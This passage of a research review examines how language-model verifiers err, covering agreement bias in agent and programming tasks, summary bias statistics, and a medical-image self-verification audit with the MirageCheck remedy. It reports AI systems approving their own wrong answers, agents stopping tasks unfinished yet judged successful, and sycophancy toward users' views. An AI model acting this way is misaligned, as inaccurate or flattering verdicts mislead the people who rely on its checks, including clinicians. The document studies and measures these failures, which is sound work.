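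In one example, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It searched, put the first result in the cart and stopped. An ordinary verifier called this a success. In the first step of SGV, the model listed sorting the results by price, checking the packaging and going to the checkout as steps in the task. In the second step, it pointed out that the agent had neither compared prices nor checked the packaging, and judged the attempt a partial success, which counts as a rejection.

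Most of the benefit seems to come from hiding the attempt during the first step. When a single prompt asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for both the task description and the verdict, FAR on web tasks fell from 53% to 51%. Splitting the prompt into two steps lowered it to 33%, and writing a dedicated prompt for the first step lowered it to 29%. Andrade and colleagues suggest that a model that can see the attempt describes the task in a way that fits what the agent did. Giving the verifier a web search tool worked less well than SGV. With thinking turned off, FAR rose from 53% to 56%. With thinking turned on, it fell from 45% to 39%, but FRR rose from 10% to 27%.

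SGV lowered FAR in all 14 configurations, by 8 to 25 percentage points, and raised FRR in 13 of them, by 1 to 6 points. Some of these extra false rejections are debatable. For example, a script passes an agent that bought the right item without comparing prices, while SGV may reject the same attempt for skipping the comparison.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the generator errs. For GPT-4.1 Mini, SGV lowered FAR by 25 points and raised FRR by 4. With a generator that errs only 2% of the time, the break-even formula from the previous section gives 49 × 4 / 25, or about 8, so SGV would be worthwhile only if a false acceptance were at least eight times as harmful as a false rejection. In the agent experiments, where about 60% of attempts failed, SGV would be worthwhile even if a false acceptance were much less harmful than a false rejection.

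The researchers also let verifiers supervise web agents as they worked, sending an agent back to try again after a rejection. The agent completed 45% of tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary verifier and 54% with SGV. False rejections did little harm. SGV wrongly rejected the agent's work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still succeeded on most of these, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure. The agent used 2.2 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with SGV as it did alone, and 1.5 times as many with the ordinary verifier.

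### The same lean in programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore measured the same tendency, which they called *agreeableness bias*. They had 14 language models write comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged all 14 models' comments. The judging prompt attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and included a warning that they might be invalid.

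Human experts labelled 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 453 (about 7.5%) invalid. Most of the 14 verifiers accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones, a FAR above 75%. A verifier exactly at those two limits would be about 91% accurate, compared with about 92.5% for one that accepted every comment.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, catching the most invalid comments of any model (53.5%) but accepting the fewest valid ones (83.8%). Its accuracy was therefore around 82%, which would make it look like one of the worst verifiers.

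Simple majority voting was weak here too, catching only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Over a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 models. Jain and colleagues proposed a *minority veto*, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 models call it invalid. This caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

They describe the veto as mitigating the bias to a large extent, and it did for their purpose, which was to estimate what share of each generator's comments were valid. After they repaired badly formatted verdicts, the veto's estimates were off by at most 2.8 percentage points. But such an estimate can be close because errors cancel. With a FAR of 69%, wrongly accepted comments make up about 5% of all comments, and with an FRR of 4.5%, wrongly rejected ones make up about 4%. The estimated share of valid comments is therefore nearly right,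 even though the veto accepts more than two thirds of the invalid ones. This cancellation doesn't help a hospital that checks individual readings.

Their second method estimates each verifier's two error rates and corrects for them. If g is the share of a generator's comments that are valid, a verifier should accept this share of them:

Share accepted = g × (1 − FRR) + (1 − g) × FAR

The researchers fitted this equation to all 196 pairings of generator and verifier, using human labels to anchor the rates. With labels for five generators, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. The method assumes that a verifier's rates stay the same across generators, but both Zhou and colleagues and the agent experiments showed that they don't always.

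### Putting the lean into one number

Andrade and colleagues reported two summary statistics alongside the error rates. Both are general statistical measures, and Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had already used them to study how language models score their own translations and other work. The first, *Bias*, is the average difference between the model's score and the true score. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, a false acceptance contributes +1, a false rejection −1 and a right verdict 0. In terms of the table of verdict against truth:

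Bias = (c − b) / N = e × FAR − (1 − e) × FRR

A positive value means false acceptances outnumber false rejections. Verifier A from the hospital example has a Bias of (120 − 40) / 1,000 = +0.08, and verifier B has (24 − 136) / 1,000 = −0.11.

The second statistic, *distance skewness*, measures how lopsided the differences are. If d is the difference for one candidate, the formula compares every pair of candidates i and j:

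Distance skewness = 1 − Σ|dᵢ − dⱼ| / Σ|dᵢ + dⱼ|

With binary verdicts, d can only be +1, 0 or −1, and the sums simplify. Let p = c / N be the share of all candidates that are false acceptances and q = b / N the share that are false rejections. Averaged over all pairs, the first sum is 2(p + q)(1 − p − q) + 4pq and the second is 2(p + q)(1 − p − q) + 2p² + 2q². This gives:

Distance skewness = (p − q)² / (p + q − 2pq)

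The numerator is Bias squared, so the result is never negative and does not show which way a verifier leans. Verifier A gets 0.04 and verifier B gets 0.08. Someone who saw only these values would conclude that B is more lopsided and might assume that it is also more prone to agree, when it leans towards rejection.

Distance skewness was useful to Xu and colleagues because their translation scores ran from −25 to 0. On such a scale, a few large overestimates can balance many small underestimates, leaving Bias at zero even though the errors are lopsided. This can't happen with binary verdicts, where every error has the same size, so distance skewness adds nothing to the counts of false positives and false negatives.

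A more serious weakness is that Bias depends on the share of candidates that are wrong. Take a verifier with a FAR of 40% and an FRR of 40%, which errs equally often on right and wrong candidates. If a good generator gets 20% of the candidates wrong, the verifier's Bias is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.24, which makes it look strict. If a bad generator gets 80% wrong, the same verifier has a Bias of +0.24 and looks agreeable.

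A measure without this problem is the ratio of the odds of false acceptance to the odds of false rejection:

Odds ratio = [FAR / (1 − FAR)] / [FRR / (1 − FRR)]

The first part is the number of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts for each one it catches. The second is the number of correct candidates that it rejects for each one it accepts. A ratio of 1 means no lean, a higher ratio means a lean towards acceptance, and a lower one means a lean towards rejection. Since the generator error rate doesn't appear in the formula, a change in the mix of right and wrong candidates can't move the ratio by itself. (This is not the *diagnostic odds ratio* of medical testing, which measures how well a test separates sick from healthy people.)

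The next table shows all three measures for the even-handed verifier and for results from the two studies. The "typical verifier" accepts exactly 96% of valid comments and catches exactly 25% of invalid ones.

| Verifier and candidates | Generator error rate | FAR | FRR | Bias | Distance skewness | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed verifier, good generator | 20% | 40% | 40% | −0.24 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
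| Even-handed verifier, bad generator | 80% | 40% | 40% | +0.24 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 with thinking, web tasks | 53% | 29% | 17% | +0.08 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 with thinking, desktop tasks | 78% | 14% | 10% | +0.09 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| Typical verifier, programming comments | 7.5% | 75% | 4% | +0.02 | 0.00 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming comments | 7.5% | 46.5% | 16.2% | −0.11 | 0.08 | 4.5 |

GPT-5 missed twice as large a share of failures on web tasks as on desktop tasks, but its Bias is almost the same on both. The typical verifier of programming comments accepts three quarters of the invalid comments, yet its Bias is close to zero, which suggests balance. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts nearly half of the invalid comments, yet its negative Bias suggests that it is too strict. Clinical generators are likely to be right most of the time, so Bias would probably understate agreement bias in a hospital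 too.

The odds ratio doesn't show how often a verifier errs. A FAR of 1% with an FRR of 0.1% gives a ratio of about 10, but so do some pairs of much higher rates. The ratio also becomes unstable when either rate is close to zero. GPT-4.1 Mini's ratio on the combined tasks is 36, but its FRR of 4% is rounded, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 32 to 41. If a verifier makes no false rejections, the ratio is infinite.

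A verifier's tendency to accept is also separate from its ability to tell correct candidates from incorrect ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of candidates at random has an odds ratio of 81 but no ability to tell them apart. Both properties can be determined from FAR and FRR together, but not from any single number. Andrade and colleagues likewise call for results that show how well a verifier recognises correct behaviour and, especially, flawed behaviour.

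### Self-preference and sycophancy

Two other biases can make a model approve wrong answers. One is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own output. Xu and colleagues had models repeatedly revise their own work using their own feedback. In one case, GPT-4 and human assessment both scored a translation −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 scored it 0, which is perfect, while the human score was still −11.

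That result is consistent with self-preference but doesn't establish it on its own. Bias is measured by comparing a model's scores for its own text with the true scores, so a model that overrated everyone's translations would get the same result. To separate the two, a researcher has to compare a verifier's judgments of its own wrong answers with its judgments of equally difficult wrong answers from other sources. The difference is the verifier's own-error dependence.

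Andrade and colleagues argue that self-preference can't explain their results, because the verifiers saw screenshots and actions rather than text the agent had written, and models from other families also approved too many failures. Jain and colleagues found agreement bias even when nearly all the comments came from other models.

The two biases probably still add to each other in practice. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the generator was the same model or came from the same family. They also measured how closely each generator's solutions resembled each verifier's, for 24 pairs within a family and 108 pairs across families. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were more like their own. A model may therefore approve its own errors because it would make them again, whether or not it recognises its own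 work. This evidence is correlational, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with the user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) uses personas who agree and personas who disagree, and counts a case as sycophantic when the verdict matches the user's persona. A researcher can test a verifier for sycophancy by keeping the candidate the same and changing what the user claims to believe. If a clinician says a correct reading looks wrong, a sycophantic verifier may reject it, so sycophancy can raise FRR as well as FAR. Agreement bias can occur without the user expressing an opinion, and the prompt in the agent experiments included an instruction not to assume the work was correct or incorrect.

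The two might share a cause. Andrade and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that training on human ratings leads models to treat what pleases people as true.

### Verifiers that lean towards rejection

Some verifiers are too strict. GPT-4 rejected nearly all the correct graph colourings in the experiment described earlier. The maths scoring model with a FAR of 2.0% and an FRR of 39.2% has an odds ratio of about 0.03. However, Gupta and Joshi note that the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted and may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

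The kind of verifier can affect errors more than the task does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes two verifiers applied to answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500. A rule-based program made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances. It rejected 0.028672, for example, because the answer key gave the same number as a fraction. A language model made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances, including one of a solution whose final answer was blank.

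The percentages given earlier for these two checkers (10.4% for the program, 16.2% and 33.6% for the language model) are these counts divided by all 500 answers. FRR and FAR divide by only the correct answers and only the wrong answers, respectively, so the language model's FRR and FAR are higher than those percentages. At most 419 of the answers were wrong and at most 332 were correct, so its FAR was at least 40% and its FRR at least 24%. The original percentages are enough to calculate Bias, which is −0.10 for the program and +0.17 for the language model, but not the odds ratio.

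SGV can also shift a verifier from leaning towards acceptance to leaning towards rejection. GPT-5 with thinking and SGV had a FAR of 13% and an FRR of 15%, giving an odds ratio of 0.85, a slight lean towards rejection. Its Bias was still +0.02 because most of the attempts it judged were failures.

A bias towards rejection can also come from some broken checks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of agents. Some of these programs reject every attempt at their task, including correct ones, and they account for 88–96% of each model's false rejections. An average FRR of 30% could therefore mean that most of the programs work well and nearly a third are useless. A developer would need the error rates for each task to see that rewording the prompt to make the verifier more lenient is the wrong fix.

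## An audit of self-verification on medical images

Most of the evidence on agreement bias so far comes from web tasks, programming and mathematics. Jin and colleagues looked for it in medicine with their *VeriMap* audit, in which vision-language models answered questions about medical images and then checked their own answers. Jin and colleagues posted the study in May 2026 and have since revised it heavily. The results below are from the revised version, except for a few that appear only in the first.

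### How the audit worked

The researchers tested six models that anyone can download. Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal are general-purpose, while MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B are medical models. All six are small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The questions came from five public sets. VQA-RAD and SLAKE cover radiology, PathVQA covers pathology, PMC-VQA uses figures from medical papers, and MedXpert-QA contains expert-level questions. Pairing each model with each set gave 30 settings.

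Each model answered each question once, and the researchers kept those answers fixed, so any difference between two ways of checking comes from the check. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context. A separate language model decided which answers were correct by comparing them with the reference answers. It accepted synonyms but gave no partial credit, and an expert checked 100 of its labels.

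In the first version, the verifier could also answer "uncertain". The revised prompt allows only "correct" or "incorrect". This may have raised FAR, since removing the middle label raised it on web tasks in the agent experiments.

### Most wrong answers passed

The verifiers accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average, and FAR was higher than FRR in 27 of the 30 settings. The table averages each verifier's results over the five question sets. The FRR column can be calculated from the other two columns.

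| Verifier | FAR | FRR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 36% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 30% | 57% |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 20% | 57% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 17% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 7% | 53% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 3% | 53% |
| Average | 71% | 19% | 55% |

Random verdicts would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, and none of these verifiers got above 59%. Phi-4 has the lowest FAR mainly because it is strict, as it also rejected over a third of the correct answers. If a verifier with the average rates checked a generator that errs 20% of the time, the residual error would be 17.9%. The hospital would hold back a fifth of its readings to remove about two percentage points of error.

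After statistical adjustment, the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times as high for wrong candidates as for correct ones, compared with about 11 times for the unadjusted averages in the table. This is the odds ratio from the previous section, which measures how strongly the verifiers favor acceptance. The first version reported a similar figure, 57, and concluded that a verifier inherits its generator's blind spots. But a verifier that accepted nearly everything would also get a high ratio, no matter which model wrote the answers, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge in the revision.

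The first version reported that verifiers were more lenient where the generator made more errors. This claim also looks weaker in the revision, where the rise in FAR is no longer statistically significant. Bias and distance skewness still rise, but both depend on the generator error rate.

### Whether verifiers favour their own mistakes

To test whether verifiers are especially lenient with their own errors, the researchers collected every wrong answer from all six models. There were 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions, an average of more than four per question. All six verifiers then judged every wrong answer under the same prompt, which did not name the model that wrote the answer. This produced 122,364 verdicts, and because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a false acceptance.

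Some verifiers are lenient with everyone's errors, and some models make errors that are more convincing to every verifier. Jin and colleagues separated these influences with a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that also allows for differences between individual questions. In simplified form:

Log-odds of acceptance = verifier + generator + dataset + own answer + question

- The verifier term captures how lenient each verifier is in general.
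- The generator term captures how readily all verifiers accept a given model's errors.
- The dataset term captures differences between the five question sets.
- The own-answer term applies only when the verifier wrote the answer, and each verifier has its own value.
- The question terms allow some questions to be harder to check, both for everyone and for particular verifiers.

The own-answer term is the measure of own-error dependence. It was positive for all six verifiers, with these odds ratios:

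| Verifier | Odds ratio for own wrong answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 |

Suppose a verifier accepts another model's wrong answer to a question half the time. With an odds ratio of 2.32, it would accept its own wrong answer 70% of the time, and with a ratio of 8.53, 90% of the time.

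To test whether verifiers simply favor their own answers, right or wrong, the researchers assembled 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and had all six verifiers judge them. On average, a verifier's preference for its own answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). The researchers conclude that general self-preference can't fully explain the effect.

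That conclusion depends heavily on Gemma-4, for which the difference was 26 points. The other five models average about 3 points. MedGemma, which has the highest odds ratio in the table, favoured its own correct answers by 14.0 points and its own wrong answers by 13.0, which looks like ordinary self-preference. The distinction may not matter much to a hospital, because the verifier lets through extra errors in either case, but it matters more to a developer choosing a remedy. Rewording the answer before the check might help if the model favours its own style, but not if it can't detect the mistake.

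Using a different model as the verifier is a more obvious remedy. In the first version of the study, this lowered FAR by roughly 12 to 20 points, depending on the type of question, but lowered the overall share of wrong verdicts by only 2 to 5 points. A medical verifier of the same size helped most with disease classification and differential diagnosis (choosing between several plausible conditions). On disease classification, replacing Gemma with MedGemma lowered FAR by 40 points, and replacing Qwen with Lingshu lowered it by 19. But FAR stayed above 50% for every type of question.

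A second model can also add new false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 187 of the 1,995 false alarms raised by reviewers from a different model seemed to come from the reviewer's own training. Most of these reviewers claimed that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from their training data. The researchers sorted the alarms by keyword and did not validate the method, so the 9% share is rough.

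### Why the verifiers accept wrong answers

The first version of the medical audit suggested that the verifier made little use of the image, because measures of the image's influence on the model were lower when it was checking an answer than when it was producing one. This evidence was only correlational, so for the revision Jin and colleagues changed the inputs to see which changes affected the verdict.

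The auditors first replaced the image for each accepted answer with the most similar other image, nearly always from the same dataset and type of question, and asked for a new verdict. The verifiers still accepted 74.3% of the wrong answers and 79.6% of the correct ones. (These figures are from the appendix, and the main text gives different ones.) Some verdicts changed, so the verifiers did not ignore the image completely. But the swap affected wrong and correct answers almost equally, so the image did little to help the verifiers tell them apart. The test can't show much more than this, because a similar image may contain the same finding.

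The researchers also tested whether the verifiers might be using the wrong part of the image. They used SLAKE's boxes around relevant regions to either mark the right region or crop the image to it. Marking lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of correct answers by 6.4. Cropping lowered them by 13.7 and 23.8 points, a worse result overall than leaving the image unaltered. The sample was small, with 194 pairs of model and question, and the interval for the net effect of marking ran from −8 to +11 points, so a modest benefit from marking is still possible.

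The researchers next tested whether seeing the proposed answer anchored the verifier. They hid the answer and had the model solve the problem again. Of 1,503 answers that were wrong the first time, the model corrected only 125, or 8.3%. In 75.7% of cases it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it, and in the rest it made a different error or gave an answer that was hard to classify.

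Anchoring still seems to be part of the problem. In the role-swap test, the researchers replaced each of 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted with a rival answer and asked for another verdict. Phi-4 also accepted the rival in 73% of cases. When the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. A consistent misreading of the image can't explain these verdicts, because no reading supports both answers. The test covered only one model, on cases where it had already accepted the first answer, so it doesn't show how often this happens in general. But Phi-4 had the lowest FAR of the six verifiers, so the problem isn't confined to the most lenient ones.

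A final experiment tested whether giving the verifiers a fact about the image helped. The question was whether a marked region lay left or right of the centre of the image, or above or below it. Verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts with no added fact, 44% with the coordinate that was irrelevant to the question, and 57% with the coordinate that settled it. Jin and colleagues conclude that more information helps only if it distinguishes the proposed answer from the alternative. Even 57% is low, because the verifier then had only to compare a number with the midpoint. Leaving out attempts with no usable verdict raises it only to 60%. Part of the difficulty therefore lies in applying a fact to the verdict, which better image perception would not fix.

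### Verdicts as feedback

Developers often feed a verifier's verdict back to the generator so that it can improve its answer. The researchers built such a loop, in which the model answers, checks the answer, reads the verdict and explanation, and answers again. In the first version, 70–87% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the type of question, were still wrong and had the verifier's approval after four rounds of revision. The loop corrected only 2–4% of the initially wrong answers.

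The revised version follows 696 questions from VQA-RAD and PathVQA through five rounds with each model. Between 76% and 98.5% of the questions that a model first got wrong received at least one false acceptance. This share rises with the number of checks, even if the verifier's error rate stays the same. A verifier that accepted wrong answers 30% of the time, independently in each round, would reach 83% after five rounds.

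Final accuracy is easier to interpret. It fell for five of the six models, by up to 17.2 points (Qwen3-VL). The wording of the feedback may have caused some of this loss. The prompt states that the model answered a question "but a verifier assessed your answer as" correct or incorrect, and then requests a corrected answer. A model that reads this after answering correctly might change its answer needlessly. Jin and colleagues describe the experiment as a limited stress test and don't claim that every feedback loop makes answers worse.

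### MirageCheck

The remedy they propose, *MirageCheck*, rechecks only the answers that the verifier has accepted. Suppose it has accepted "no pneumothorax" for a chest X-ray. The same model first answers the question again without seeing that answer, and this time it says there is a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. Three steps follow, each in a fresh context:

1. *Contrast.* The model sees the two answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them. For example, it might ask whether the fine lung markings at the top left reach the chest wall.
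2. *Measure.* The model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. *Bind.* The model sees the recorded observation and both answers, in random order and without labels showing which one is the candidate. It picks the answer that the observation supports.

The system keeps the acceptance if the model picks the original answer and revokes it if the model picks the rival. The rival answer only determines what to look for and doesn't count as a vote. On VQA-RAD and SLAKE, counting the rival as a vote left accuracy at 63.0%, while choosing by the recorded evidence raised it to 64.3% and lowered FAR from 63% to 48%.

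Across all 30 settings, average FAR fell from 71% with ordinary self-verification to 45% with MirageCheck. Self-Grounded Verification (SGV), the two-step method from the agent experiments, averaged 59%. The gap between MirageCheck and SGV is 19.4 points in the main results table but 14.6 in the abstract and the results for individual models. SGV was also less reliable here than with agents, and raised Phi-4's FAR from 46% to 58%.

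MirageCheck's FRR is less prominent in the paper. Calculated from the reported FAR and balanced accuracy, it averages 36%, compared with 19% for ordinary self-verification and 26% for SGV. With a generator that errs 20% of the time, replacing ordinary self-verification with MirageCheck would lower the residual error from 17.9% to 14.8% but raise the share of all readings rejected from 21% to 39%. By the break-even formula, MirageCheck is the better choice at that error rate if a false acceptance is at least 2.6 times as bad as a false rejection. If the generator errs only 2% of the time, a false acceptance must be about 32 times as bad.

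To find out whether MirageCheck was merely stricter, the researchers compared it with two simpler ways of revoking acceptances. These are the results on PMC-VQA:

| Method | FAR | FRR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-verification | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Revoke acceptances at random | 66.3% | 23.1% | 55.3% |
| Revoke if a second answer disagrees | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
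| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

The paper describes the random control as having the same rejection budget as MirageCheck, but the figures are inconsistent with this. Random rejection revoked only about 9% of acceptances, while MirageCheck revoked 44% of the false acceptances and 19% of the correct ones.

A properly matched control would still support the researchers' conclusion. Revoking a share r of acceptances at random multiplies the acceptance rates of both wrong and correct answers by 1 − r. Youden's J is the difference between those rates, so it shrinks by the same factor, and balanced accuracy moves towards 50%. For example, revoking 30% at random would give a FAR of 51%, an FRR of 40% and a balanced accuracy of 54.5%. MirageCheck more than doubled J, from 0.13 to 0.28, but random revocation can't increase J, whatever share of acceptances it revokes.

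MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per case, so the researchers also tested simpler ways of using nine calls. On MedXpert-QA and PMC-VQA, a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts had a FAR of 76% and an FRR of 11%, compared with 56% and 25% for MirageCheck. Solving the problem nine times and checking for agreement gave a FAR of over 99%. These comparisons use only the 1,103 of 2,400 cases in which all three methods returned a verdict, and the excluded cases may differ from these.

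Hiding information at each step seems to help a little. On PathVQA, showing the model the two answers during the measuring step raised FAR by 3.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.6). Showing it the original candidate during the last step raised FAR by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

Compared with SGV, MirageCheck lowered FAR in 29 of the 30 settings and tied in the other. But balanced accuracy fell for five of the six models on MedXpert-QA, perhaps because those questions depend less on a single visible detail. For MedGemma, average FAR was almost identical, at 52% with MirageCheck and 53% with SGV.

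In the feedback loop, MirageCheck cut the share of initially wrong answers that ever received a false acceptance from 88% to 43%. MedGemma was again an exception, with more false acceptances on three of the five question sets. Final accuracy rose only from 38.6% to 41.3%, and nearly a third of that gain came from Qwen3-VL on VQA-RAD. The gain was probably small because, as the hidden-answer test showed, a model that learns its answer is wrong usually still can't find the right one. In a hospital, MirageCheck would therefore be more useful for deciding which readings to send to a radiologist than for correcting them automatically.

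### Larger models and clinical use

No independent group seems to have published a replication or detailed critique of the audit, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a frontier model. The six models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the 71% figure is not a good estimate for those systems.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models would do better. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote when solving olympiad problems. They tested 29 verifiers on these steps, including the same three models. They report balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for correct steps and the rejection rate for wrong ones. The two error rates can be calculated from these figures, but the calculation doesn't show which rate is which. The rates are 21% and 6% for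 GPT-5, and 56% and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4. The higher one is presumably FAR, since weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. These results are for 2025 models checking written mathematics, but GPT-5's result shows that a FAR near 70% isn't inevitable.

Other evidence suggests that size alone won't remove own-error dependence. Lu and colleagues tested 21 instruction-trained or reasoning models as verifiers. Models that were better at solving problems had a higher FAR on their own answers and those of related models, but a slightly lower FAR on answers from other families. The tasks involved only text, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. Larger models can also accept meaningless text. In tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 81% of the time on average, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

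Most work on larger models for medical images concerns how well they answer. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found GPT-5 moderately accurate on questions about brain tumours, much better than GPT-4o on mammograms, and not quite ready for independent clinical use. These results describe GPT-5's performance as a generator, so they can't be converted into a FAR or an FRR.

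The audit's questions also differ from those in clinical work. Each has a short reference answer that someone could judge from the image alone, whereas a radiologist may also have the patient's history, blood tests and earlier scans. Jin and colleagues say that MirageCheck doesn't address cases that depend on such information, and that their results don't validate autonomous clinical use. No clinician acted on the verdicts, so the audit can't show how many of the false acceptances a radiologist would have caught.

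## How to estimate the error rates and their uncertainty

Jin and colleagues had more than 20,000 wrong answers to test their medical verifiers on. A hospital testing its own verifier may have only a few dozen, because a good generator makes few mistakes. Its FAR estimate could then be very inaccurate by chance, even if the test covers a thousand readings.

### Why the number of wrong candidates matters

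Only wrong candidates enter the calculation of FAR, so adding correct ones to a test does nothing for its precision. The usual way to express precision is a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. One simple method adds two imaginary acceptances and two imaginary rejections to the counts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a version of it because it works better for small samples. With c for the wrong candidates accepted and d for those rejected:

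Adjusted FAR = (c + 2) / (c + d + 4)

Interval = adjusted FAR ± 1.96 × √[adjusted FAR × (1 − adjusted FAR) / (c + d + 4)]

Verifier A accepted 120 of 200 wrong readings. Its adjusted FAR is 122 / 204, or 59.8%, with an interval of 53% to 67%. The same calculation for its 40 false rejections among 800 correct readings gives an FRR interval of 3.7% to 6.8%.

Suppose the hospital tests A on 1,000 readings from the upgraded generator, which errs 2% of the time. If A accepts 12 of the 20 wrong readings, the estimated FAR is still 60%, but the interval runs from 39% to 78%. The next table shows how many readings a hospital would have to check to narrow this interval.

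| Wrong readings | Interval for a FAR of 60% | Readings to check if 20% are wrong | Readings to check if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39–78% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 46–72% | 250 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 53–67% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 800 | 57–63% | 4,000 | 40,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many wrong readings. A developer could get them with less effort by planting errors in correct readings, but if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, the measured FAR would be too low.

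### When the verifier catches every error

Suppose a vendor tests a verifier on 60 wrong readings and the verifier rejects all of them. The observed FAR is 0%, but a verifier with a true FAR of F would reject all 60 with probability (1 − F)^60. That probability is 5% when F is 4.9%, so the test can't rule out a FAR of nearly 5%.

Medical researchers use a shortcut for this calculation, the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper limit for the risk as about 3 / n when a treatment harmed none of the n patients in a trial and n is above 30. For 60 wrong readings with no false acceptances, the limit is 3 / 60, or 5%. A vendor who wants to claim a FAR below 1% needs about 300 wrong readings with no false acceptances. If the generator errs 2% of the time, that means checking 15,000 readings.

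The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If only 10 of the vendor's 60 wrong readings involved a collapsed lung, the sample is too small for the shortcut, and the exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. The same flawless test therefore supports an upper limit of about 5% for wrong readings overall, but only 26% for the collapsed-lung errors that the hospital may fear most.

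### Repeated readings from one patient

These calculations assume that each wrong reading is independent of the others. But one patient may have had four X-rays, and if an old scar caused the verifier to misread one of them, it probably caused the same error on the rest. Four such readings carry less information than four readings from different patients.

A standard approximation for the effective number of independent readings is the total number of readings divided by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of readings per patient and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same patient. Suppose verifier A's 200 wrong readings came from 50 patients with four readings each, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 2.5, so the effective number is about 80, and the interval for FAR widens from 53–67% to about 49–70%.

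A hospital rarely knows ρ, but it can use a *bootstrap* instead of estimating it. A computer draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has drawn as many patients as the set contains, and keeps all the readings of each patient it draws. It recalculates FAR from these readings, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends resampling whatever unit matches the design of the test, but does not study dependent test cases.

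The bootstrap fails when there are no false acceptances, because every resample will also have none. In that case, a cautious hospital can calculate the exact limit from the number of patients rather than the number of readings. If the vendor's 60 wrong readings came from 20 patients, the upper limit for FAR would be 14%.

Repeated verdicts cause a similar problem. Running the verifier eight times on each of 200 wrong readings yields 1,600 verdicts, which help measure its consistency but still test it on only 200 errors.

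### Correcting the share of accepted outputs

A hospital also needs the generator error rate for its own patients, because residual error depends on it. The share of readings that the verifier accepts is not a reliable estimate of the share that are correct. In one set of readings, 80% are correct, but verifier A accepts 88% of the set and verifier B accepts 69%.

Lee and colleagues correct this with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula is a rearrangement of the equation that Jain and colleagues fitted to comments on students' programs:

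True accuracy = (share accepted − FAR) / (1 − FRR − FAR)

For verifier A, this is (0.88 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.60) = 0.28 / 0.35 = 80%. For verifier B, it is (0.688 − 0.12) / 0.71, which is also 80%.

The uncorrected share is too high when true accuracy is below FAR / (FAR + FRR) and too low when it is above that value, which is 92% for verifier A. If the generator improves to 98% accuracy, A accepts only 94% of its readings, so the uncorrected share understates the generator's accuracy.

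### The labels and the interval

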